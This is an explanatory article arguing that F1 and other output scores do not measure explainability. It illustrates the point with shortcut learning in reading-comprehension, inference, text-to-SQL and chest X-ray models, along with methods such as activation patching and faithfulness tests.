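# Explainability as a Measurable Property of Machine Learning Models, and Why F1 Does Not Measure It

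## What an F1 score counts and what explainability adds

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of how a machine learning model reaches its outputs. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following hand-written rules. The most capable kind, the deep neural network, turns an input into an answer through millions of learned numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Machine learning models now contribute to medical diagnoses, loan decisions and jail sentences, and some laws, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, entitle people to information about the reasoning behind automated decisions.

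Researchers who build these models mostly report performance metrics rather than measures of explainability. A performance metric is any score that compares outputs with correct answers, and the F1 score is among the most common. Even a high F1 score gives no information about whether a model works the way its makers intended, because it is calculated only from the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

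### The counts behind the score

A classifier sorts cases into classes, for instance patients into ill and well. Researchers test it on cases it was not trained on and whose correct classes they know, then count four kinds of result. True positives (TP) are ill patients the model flags as ill, and false negatives (FN) are ill patients it misses. False positives (FP) are well patients it flags, and true negatives (TN) are well patients it does not flag. These four counts form a two-by-two table called the confusion matrix. Most classifiers compute a number for each case and flag the case if the number passes a threshold, so one model can yield a different confusion matrix at each threshold.

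Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, TP/(TP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. A model with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18, so a good F1 requires both to be high. Accuracy is the share of all cases, positive and negative, that the model gets right. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves through its whole range. The area under it equals the chance that the model gives a randomly picked positive case a higher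 score than a randomly picked negative one, with ties counting half.

The F1 formula comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces it to van Rijsbergen's 1979 book *Information Retrieval*. It got its current name in 1992, at a conference on extracting information from text, apparently because someone confused it with a different function in the book that was also called F. This origin explains why the formula leaves out true negatives. A search engine correctly excludes a huge and more or less arbitrary number of irrelevant documents, and adding another million to the collection should not change its score. True negatives matter more in a clinic, where they are the people correctly told that they are well.

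F1 also combines missed positives and false alarms into one number, so classifiers that make different errors can have the same score. Christen and colleagues give two confusion matrices for the same 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive. One classifier misses 105 positives and raises 12 false alarms; the other misses 20 and raises 148. Both have an F1 of 0.769. They conclude that nobody should report F1 without precision and recall. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, goes further and calls the measure unsuitable for most of the contexts in which people use it. These criticisms concern how well F1 summarises a model's errors. Better summaries exist, but they are all calculated from the model's outputs and the correct answers, so changing the metric does not help with the problem that follows.

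### Two models with the same score

Suppose a hospital tests two models on the chest X-rays of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. The lung model responds to changes in the lung tissue, and the mark model responds to a small mark that one of the hospital's scanners leaves in the corner of the image. Staff tend to send sicker patients to that scanner, so the mark appears on the X-rays of 80 ill patients and 20 well ones. A second hospital also has 100 ill patients in 1,000, but there the mark appears on half the X-rays in each group.

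| Model and hospital | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung model, first hospital | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Mark model, first hospital | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Lung model, second hospital | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Mark model, second hospital | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

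The lung model keeps its F1 score, assuming diseased lungs look the same at both hospitals. The mark model's F1 drops to 0.17, slightly worse than the 0.18 from flagging every patient. AUC follows the same pattern. If both models answer only yes or no, each has an AUC of 0.89 at the first hospital, and the mark model's AUC falls to 0.50, the level of chance, at the second. These numbers are invented, but real X-ray models have used hospital marks in much the same way. A feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but is not what the task is about is usually called a shortcut.

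F1 is calculated only from a model's outputs and the correct answers. If two models give the same output on every test case, they get the same score, even if they calculate those outputs differently. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that most evaluation metrics need only predictions and correct answers, which is why researchers can compute them for any supervised model. Lipton infers that when people also ask for an interpretation, they must want something these metrics do not capture.

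Another F1 score, measured at the second hospital, was enough to expose the mark model. But somebody first had to have data in which the mark and the illness did not reliably occur together, and had to think of testing the model on it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) points out that for complex tasks nobody can list all the scenarios in which a system may fail. An accurate explanation ("it flags anyone with the mark") would have revealed the problem at the first hospital. With that explanation and a count of the marks at the second hospital, someone could even have worked out the 0.17 in advance. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for this sort of reason that interpretation should be used alongside benchmark scores, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

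In some cases, more test data of the same kind would not help either. Lipton describes a model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment, so further records from the same source would have confirmed the prediction. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Someone might have noticed this problem beforehand by inspecting how the model used asthma, but not from its score alone.

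### Faithful, plausible and simulatable

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) notes that writers use "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" more or less interchangeably with "explainability", even though the terms differ slightly in meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim count a system as interpretable if people can get an explanation of it in words that make sense to them. This definition doesn't require the explanation to be true, so an understandable but false explanation can satisfy it.

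Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. A heatmap is an image shaded to show which regions counted most towards an output. For the mark model, a heatmap that highlighted the corner of the picture would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would be right, and far more valuable than a plausible but wrong one that highlighted the lungs. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, that a person looking at a strange heatmap cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or in the method that drew the heatmap. A sensible-looking heatmap is no safer, since a faulty method can draw a reassuring picture of a faulty model. Lipton warns that if developers tune explanations until people like them,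 the explanations may end up plausible but misleading, and compares this with college admissions, where words like "leadership" have sometimes been used to hide racial discrimination.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output from its input and an explanation. Lipton's version is stricter, requiring that a person given the input and the model's parameters be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Both versions judge the person against the model's output rather than the correct answer, so simulatability is quite different from F1. Someone who knows that the mark model flags the mark, and who can see the mark, will predict all 1,000 of its outputs at the second hospital, including the 500 mistakes, so simulatability there is perfect even though F1 is 0.17. Conversely, a network could be nearly always right even though nobody could predict its next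 answer except by knowing the correct one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same separation in its guidance, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). Under these principles, an explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs that its intended audience can understand and that correctly reflect how it produced them. It should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its answer. Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy, whether the system's judgment is right, from explanation accuracy, whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached that judgment. A system can have either without the other. For example, when the mark model flags a healthy patient and the explanation points to the mark, the decision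 is wrong but the explanation is accurate. Phillips and colleagues note that decision accuracy has established metrics, while those for explanation accuracy were still being developed when they wrote.

One of the methods they describe can use F1 to measure an explanation rather than a model's performance. A researcher builds a simple stand-in for an opaque model, perhaps a short list of rules, and treats the opaque model's outputs as the correct answers. F1 or another ordinary metric then measures how closely the stand-in agrees with the model. The score still compares only outputs. If the lung model and the mark model flag exactly the same 100 patients at the first hospital, the lung model has an F1 of 1.0 as a stand-in for the mark model, even though it gives a completely false account of how the mark model works. Phillips and colleagues report a similar caution from Lakkaraju and Bastani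 that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead its users.

Other tests alter the input. For example, a researcher can delete the pixels identified in an explanation as important and measure how much the output changes. Painting over the mark would change the answer of the model that relies on the mark, but painting over the lungs would not. Comparing outputs on the unaltered images could not provide this evidence. These tests can miss a clue the model used, because deleting one of two redundant clues may leave the output unchanged. Different faithfulness scores can also give conflicting results for the same explanation.

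### What explainability is a property of

Lipton spends much of his paper disputing the common view that decision trees and linear formulas are inherently explainable and neural networks are not. A linear formula with thousands of terms, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The weights of a linear formula seem to have a plain meaning, but they change with the choice of inputs. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. To match a neural network's performance, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs that nobody can interpret individually.

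Lipton therefore splits transparency, an understanding of the model's own mechanism, into three levels. A model is simulatable, in the strict sense, if a person can grasp it as a whole. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if there are guarantees about its training procedure, such as a proof that training always arrives at a single solution. Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency but can fail on the other two. Post-hoc explanations are separate from transparency because they are produced after the fact, as a sentence, a heatmap or a set of similar past cases, and need not reveal the mechanism. Lipton remarks that humans offer only this kind of explanation.

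When explanations are post-hoc, explainability is not a property of the model alone. Replacing a false heatmap with a true one does not change the mark model, but it does change what people can know about it. Faithfulness is therefore a property of an explanation and the model it describes together, and sometimes it holds only for a single case. Lipton notes that changing one pixel can make a heatmap look very different, so a faithful explanation of one decision may not apply to the next.

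Usefulness also depends on the audience. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's view that interpretability is not intrinsic to a model and exists only for a particular audience, such as engineers, users or the people whom a decision affects, each with different goals. NIST's requirement that the intended audience understand the explanation likewise makes explainability depend on the audience. This requirement can also conflict with accuracy. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who explains a finding in full to a colleague, more simply to an undergraduate and differently again to friends; the short version is easier to follow but omits detail that a complete account would need.

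Being relative does not make explainability unmeasurable, because F1 is relative too. The mark model has an F1 of 0.80 on the first hospital's patients and 0.17 on the second's, and a new threshold would change the F1 of any model that grades its cases. Researchers handle this by naming the test set. Explainability poses the same kind of difficulty, though a measurement of it must specify more, namely the model, the explanation, the audience and what the audience is trying to do.

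Lipton finds that the literature uses "interpretability" for at least five aims: trust in the model, clues to cause and effect, confidence that the model will carry over to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and assurance of fair treatment. An explanation can serve one aim and fail another. A diagnostic model that shows a doctor several similar past cases may be informative without revealing how it works. A person refused credit needs reasons specific enough to contest. Someone looking for the causes of a disease wants hypotheses to test by experiment, and the model's associations, however clearly described, do not establish causes. Trust is the hardest of the five to define. If it means only confidence that the model will perform well, Lipton says, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. Lipton insists that anyone making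 a claim about interpretability fix a specific definition and then show that the model or the explanation meets it.

### Levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim offer a scheme for gathering such evidence, and most later work refers to it. Its three levels differ in how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose, the experimenter measures the quality of their diagnoses. If a system gives homework hints, the experimenter measures how well students do on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with those achieved using human-written explanations, which are a demanding baseline. These experiments give the strongest evidence but are the most expensive, since experts' time is scarce.

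Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, using simplified tasks that laypeople can do. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output for a given input, whether or not that output is correct, or say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The first task mostly tests plausibility, while the other two test whether participants have learned anything about the model from the explanation.

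In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal stand-in for explanation quality, such as the number of variables in a formula or the depth of a tree, without testing people. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim say someone should already have shown, in experiments with people, that the stand-in tracks what people can understand. They also doubt that such measures apply across different kinds of models, because it is unclear how to compare a model that uses few variables with one that uses few typical examples.

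The mark model shows why the condition is there. Its rule has only one input, so it would score as very simple on any count of complexity, and laypeople would predict its outputs without error. Neither result would show whether the explanation helps radiologists make better diagnoses, which only an experiment with radiologists could establish.

### The state of measurement

Dembinsky and colleagues give the fullest picture of evaluation without human participants, the only level their review covers. They went through 1,459 papers, kept 362 that had proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Faithfulness, which they call fidelity, is the most common target, with 18 groups measuring it directly and three more in part. Twelve groups concern plausibility. Coverage is also uneven across types of explanation. There are 25 groups available for attributions, which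 score each input variable's influence on an output, but only two are recorded as having been used on explanations in ordinary language.

Despite this abundance, there is no standard. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score, and Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreement on when to use each one. Where there is no threshold, they advise comparing an explanation with a random or naive one, which is a modest but usable test. The most common approach, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known right answer, often the parts of the input that human annotators marked as important. But Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a model need not reason as the annotators do. The comparison therefore tends to favor plausible explanations, and a truthful explanation of the mark model would fail it.

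In a separate review of the field, *Measuring Interpretability*, Goel and Weber (2025) concluded more bluntly that no existing approach measures interpretability directly. Researchers instead quantify aspects associated with it, of which the review identifies four, and they have not agreed on an objective measure. The journal version (Goel and Weber, 2026) repeats the finding.

Dembinsky and colleagues list proposals for combining the aspects of explainability into a single number, some by weighted sums and some by harmonic means. The history of F1 is a reason to be cautious about this. Christen and colleagues object that precision and recall each estimate a definite probability, but their harmonic mean doesn't correspond to any objective feature of the classifier. A harmonic mean of faithfulness and simplicity would be even harder to interpret, and it would hide the most important case,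 an explanation that is simple and convincing but false.

*xMICD* (2026), which deals with ways of representing patients' diagnosis codes as model inputs, reports that interpretability at the input level has no widely accepted quantitative metric, unlike predictive performance. It therefore grades each representation as having, partly having or lacking each of five qualities, including readability and a clear trail back to the original data. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compare many kinds of model and give F1 scores for all the classifiers. They compare interpretability only within each model family, counting non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees. They don't rank all the models together because no one has established how to convert between the two counts.

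## Reading and query tests passed without doing the task

The mark model is invented, but by 2017 language researchers had found real models with a similar weakness. These models had high F1 scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a reading test that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016). Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the model has to pick out the stretch of text in the paragraph that answers each question.

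### F1 for a written answer

SQuAD's F1 counts words because the dataset has no positive and negative cases. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the correct answer, and recall is the share of words in the correct answer that the model's answer includes. Both ignore punctuation and articles. Suppose the correct answer is "monsoon trough" and the model gives "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the model's answer has four words, two of them correct. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. Exact match, a stricter measure that Rajpurkar and colleagues also report, scores this answer zero.

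When several people have answered a question, the model's score for that question is its highest F1 against any one of their answers. The test score is the average over all questions, usually written as a percentage. This scoring makes some allowance for disagreement about where an answer begins and ends, which is how people's answers mostly differed. But as with any F1 score, a model that finds the right name by matching keywords gets the same 100 as one that followed the paragraph.

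According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 score was 67.75 in August 2016, passed the human score of 91.22 in September 2018, and reached 95.38 in 2020.

### One misleading sentence

Partway through that rise, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Jia and Liang ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled an answer to the question but was about something else. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. When they added that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, a model that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean.

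A program drafted these sentences. It first changed the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became one about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then combined the altered question with a stock false answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park", to form a statement. Five crowdworkers each corrected the English, and three more threw out any version that was ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer. The program then tried the remaining versions on the model and kept whichever produced the worst answer.

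The sixteen models' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, partly because the test used the worst of up to five versions. With one version picked at random, the average was 46.6, still a fall of almost 29 points. People who answered the same questions with one random version dropped only from 92.6 to 89.2.

Jia and Liang examined four of the models more closely and found that in 96.6% of the cases where the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had taken its answer from that sentence. The models apparently could not tell a sentence that answered the question from one that shared many of its words. The original ranking was also a poor predictor of how well models would do on the altered paragraphs. The model with the highest original F1, 81.1, fell to 39.4, while the seventh-ranked model fell from 78.5 to 46.6, the highest score on the altered paragraphs.

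A model can get a high F1 score by learning a new shortcut, even on a test designed to catch shortcuts. A model trained on paragraphs with added sentences scored 70.4 on the altered test, compared with 34.8 without this training. Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, and the retrained model scored 39.2. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the stock answers.

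McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, first guessed what the shortcut was. Their models had to decide whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another, a task called natural language inference. A model could do this quite well by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. In the training data of MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it. The researchers built a test set, HANS, in which this rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

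BERT, a leading model at the time, scored 84.1% on the MNLI test. On the HANS pairs where the word-matching rule gives the wrong answer, it averaged about 16%, and on the pairs where the two narrower versions of the rule do, it averaged 4% and 16%. Guessing would give 50%, and three people with a background in linguistics averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar contrast for BERT, with 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the pairs where the word-matching rule fails. The rule does not fully describe BERT, because BERT correctly rejected about half of the pairs in which the second sentence repeated an "if" or "unless" clause from the first. McCoy and colleagues therefore say only that the models behaved as if they had adopted such rules.

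### Inserted text and recent models

Recent models handle irrelevant text much better on average. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested eight models on questions from four benchmarks, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. It asked each question 20 times alone and 20 times after about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of nonsense words. Adding the nonsense words changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark.

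The average hides larger changes on individual questions. If filler lowers accuracy by 30 points on ten questions and raises it by 30 points on ten others, the average does not change. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average drop in accuracy on the tenth of questions where it fell most, after subtracting the drop expected by chance. For GPT-5.5, this drop was between 4.3 and 12.2 points, depending on the benchmark. For the older GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, it was 26.2 points, although average accuracy fell by only 2.1. Different models also failed on different questions, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the questions alone. More reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its drop on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 points to 6.4.

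Meaningless filler is an easier test than Jia and Liang's because it doesn't resemble an answer. Text that does resemble one still lowers the scores of newer models. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points when its input included four plausible but misleading paragraphs. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares random documents with distractors that a language model wrote to suit each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 87.3 on the reading test MuSiQue with no added text, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a tailored distractor. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 85.0 to 64.3 with tailored distractors, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the model.

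Training can also make models less sensitive to irrelevant text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut a model's scores by 30–40% on its developers' own diagnostic test, and that training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. Jia and Liang's retrained model is a reason to repeat such a test with a different kind of distractor before concluding that the weakness is gone.

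*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on MNLI, a natural language inference benchmark, after deleting the nouns from its sentences. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. Some of this may be legitimate, since verbs and negations still carry meaning. But a sentence pair without nouns often leaves out who did what to whom, so the models probably got some answers from other patterns or from memory.

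### Two networks trained to write database queries

All of these experiments expose shortcuts by changing the input and watching the output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) argues that evaluators should also look inside the model, because accuracy cannot reliably separate generalisation from memorised patterns. Its demonstration uses SQL, the standard language for database queries.

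A model needs the schema (a description of the database's tables and columns) to write a correct query, because users may call the tables and columns by other names. In one example, the user asks for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy", but the database has a table called "backup" with a column called "website". The correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`. Every query in the dataset has this simple form, so the only real difficulty is finding the right table and column names.

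Habibi and colleagues trained two copies of a small network, which had previously learned only from short stories, to write queries. Every training example included the schema for one copy and omitted it for the other. They tested both copies with and without the schema in the prompt. Field-name accuracy is the share of table and column names a model gets right, while exact match requires the whole query to be right.

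| Schema in training | Schema in test prompt | Exact match | Field-name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The schema-free network got 93.5% of the names right without access to them. It had presumably learned which names usually go with which words, for instance that a request for a "url" tends to mean a column called "website", and the test data mostly followed the same patterns. Habibi and colleagues compare this with the 99.1% scored by the network trained with schemas, and conclude that standard scores make the two look about equally capable.

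The paper's own results don't support so strong a conclusion. The schema-free network reached 72.1% exact match, against 94.0% for the network trained on schemas, and even on field names it made errors about seven times as often. Adding the schema to its prompt should have helped, but it cut exact match to 10.4%, though the network still got 83.6% of the names right. That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network was never trained on prompts with anything in that position, and the unfamiliar format alone may have caused it. The opposite test is more informative. Without the schema, the network trained on schemas wrote no correct queries, so it clearly depended on having one.

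Output scores could therefore tell the two networks apart if someone chose the right score or varied the prompt. Field-name accuracy in the ordinary condition was a poor choice. However, the scores do not explain the gap. Two networks that both consult the schema could also differ by 22 points in exact match if one did so less skilfully.

### Activation patching and the three rules

To look for a cause, Habibi and colleagues used activation patching, which tests where in a network information has its effect. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its internal activity at a chosen point, then runs it on an altered input and replaces the activity at that point with the saved values. If the original output comes back, activity at that point is enough to carry the information that the alteration removed.

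Here the two inputs were prompts that differed only in the column name in the schema, which was correct in the clean prompt and replaced by another word in the corrupted one. For each prompt, Habibi and colleagues took the network's raw score for the correct name, called a logit, and subtracted its logit for the other word. Suppose the result is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, a gap of 1.5. If patching one layer raises the corrupted result to 1.9, the patch has recovered 1.4 of the 1.5, or 93%.

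They turned this into three pass/fail rules, which they applied to 100 pairs of prompts:

- **Sensitivity:** changing the column name must shift the difference in logits by at least 0.4.
- **Recovery:** patching a single layer at the position of the column name must restore at least 90% of the gap.
- **Reuse:** the layer that most often achieves this across all the pairs must also achieve it for the pair in question.

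A pair passes only if it satisfies all three. For the network trained with schemas, 76% of pairs passed, compared with 59% for the schema-free network. There were five kinds of replacement words, with 20 pairs for each.

| Replacement for the column name | Trained with schemas | Schema-free |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym, both words column names in training | 55% | 25% |
| Synonym, neither word a column name | 80% | 45% |
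| Unrelated word, both column names | 75% | 70% |
| Unrelated word, neither a column name | 95% | 85% |
| Unrelated word, only one a column name | 75% | 70% |
| All pairs | 76% | 59% |

Of the 17 extra passes, 13 come from the two kinds of synonym. In two of the other rows, the difference is a single pair of prompts. Habibi and colleagues also report an average effect of schema training on the logits, but it is 1.23 in their text and 0.93 in their table, so the pass rates are safer to rely on. They compare the 17-point gap in pass rates with the gap in field-name accuracy, which is smaller, but the gap in exact match is larger, at 22 points.

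Another problem is that a network with no schema training passes a test for schema use more than half the time. This may be partly because the sensitivity rule ignores the direction of the change, so a network can pass even if the correct schema makes it less likely to choose the correct name. Language models also tend to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not, and this alone could produce a shift large enough to pass.

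The recovery rule may add little to the sensitivity rule. The two prompts differ in only one word, so restoring the activity at that word's position in the earliest layers nearly restores the clean prompt. Almost any network that reacts to the word should therefore show high recovery. In the network trained with schemas, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passes.

A similar question arises in *The Intrusion Pathway*, in which Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used patching to study how irrelevant text affects five older open models. For example, putting "Computers are useful" in front of "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit for "Berlin". When they replaced the activity at the last word of the prompt with that from a run without the irrelevant text, they recovered on average 97.6% of the accuracy lost on four tasks. This high recovery is unsurprising because the model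 computes its next word from that position. In a narrower and more informative intervention, they stopped about ten attention heads, the components that move information between words, from reading the irrelevant text. Blocking these heads, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the loss.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in their method. Patching can put a network into states it would never reach by itself, and the rules suit only tasks with a clear intended procedure. Until someone calibrates the thresholds on networks whose mechanism is already known, a pass rate of 76% or 59% is hard to interpret except by comparison with another network's. The network trained with schemas did stay 10 to 20 points ahead under the alternative thresholds they tried.

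### When interpretation counts as evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee et al.) sets out what such a method would have to achieve. A claim about a model's mechanism is falsifiable if a targeted test could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and on data unlike the data that first suggested it. It is predictive if it specifies in advance how the model will behave under new conditions. The claim "The schema-free network ignores the schema" could meet the last requirement, because it implies that the network will keep writing "website" for "url" when the schema gives the column a different name.

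Lee and colleagues illustrate reproducibility with a model that translates the English word "doctor", which has no gender, into the masculine form in Spanish, which requires one. Suppose someone finds a unit in the network that causes this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the unit might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to being told that the person is male, which would not. Both explanations fit the training data, so deciding between them requires sentences about a doctor who isn't described as male or a man who isn't a doctor.

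Similarly, a dataset may contain a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use. Some natural language inference datasets, for example, let a model guess the label from one of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues cite work by Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on that shortcut.

Interpreting models has sometimes helped people repair them. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that experts have named, then use those concepts to produce an answer. In one study of knee X-rays, performance improved significantly when experts corrected the predicted concepts. But Lee and colleagues find that interventions on a network's internal features often change several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but fail on similar ones, or leave several features equally plausible as the cause. They describe a feature linked to refusing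 requests that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Researchers had found it using chat data and a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards (falsifiability, predictiveness and reproducibility), and none meets them all. Concept bottleneck models produce falsifiable claims but not predictive ones. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property from a network's activity, is reproducible but may not be falsifiable or predictive. Attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each word of its input, fail on all three.

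## Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays with a higher F1 score than practising radiologists. Within a year, another group showed that networks of the same design could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and that they used this as a shortcut when it improved their score.

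### How CheXNet came to outscore radiologists

CheXNet is a 121-layer convolutional network, the standard kind of neural network for images at the time. It learned from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The training labels came from a program that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. The test used a separate set of 420 images from the collection, which four Stanford radiologists each labelled without seeing the patients' histories.

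The test had no independent diagnosis to use as the correct answer, so Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the network as a fifth reader, scored each reader against each of the other four, and averaged the results. CheXNet's F1 was 0.435 (95% confidence interval 0.387 to 0.481), and the radiologists' average was 0.387 (0.330 to 0.442). The difference was barely statistically significant, and the best of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly higher than the network.

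These F1 scores measure agreement between readers. Each radiologist's average includes a comparison with CheXNet, and F1 is the same whichever of the two is treated as the reference, because swapping them only exchanges false positives and false negatives. Removing those comparisons leaves an average F1 of about 0.37 between radiologists. CheXNet agreed with the radiologists somewhat more than they agreed with one another, which is impressive but doesn't establish that the network was more often right about who had pneumonia.

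Rajpurkar and colleagues also used heatmaps to interpret the network. Its last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse maps, each showing where a learned pattern occurs in the image. To make a heatmap for a disease, they multiplied each map by the weight the network gives that pattern when predicting the disease, then added the results. In the handful of examples they published, the heatmaps highlighted the diseased part of the chest.

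### The same design in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks of this design on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They kept X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, for testing only. They measured performance by AUC, always on images not used in training. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

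| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai alone each did worse at the other hospital. Their scores in Indiana were not clearly lower than at the hospital where they were trained, but the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

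The 0.931 in the bottom row is the most misleading result, though it looks like the best. Within each hospital, the network trained on both was about as good as the network trained on that hospital alone. It did better only when patients from both hospitals were ranked together. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia X-rays in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image puts most pairs in the right order. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, which does not use the content of the X-ray, and got an AUC of 0.861.

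The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, where recognising the hospital did not help. This was still the highest of the three Indiana scores, so pooling the data had not made the network worse for new patients, but it had made the internal score a poor forecast of how well the network would do elsewhere.

Hospital differences matter only if the network can detect them in the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Heatmaps showed a strong response to the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least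 95% certainty, so the network did not need the token.

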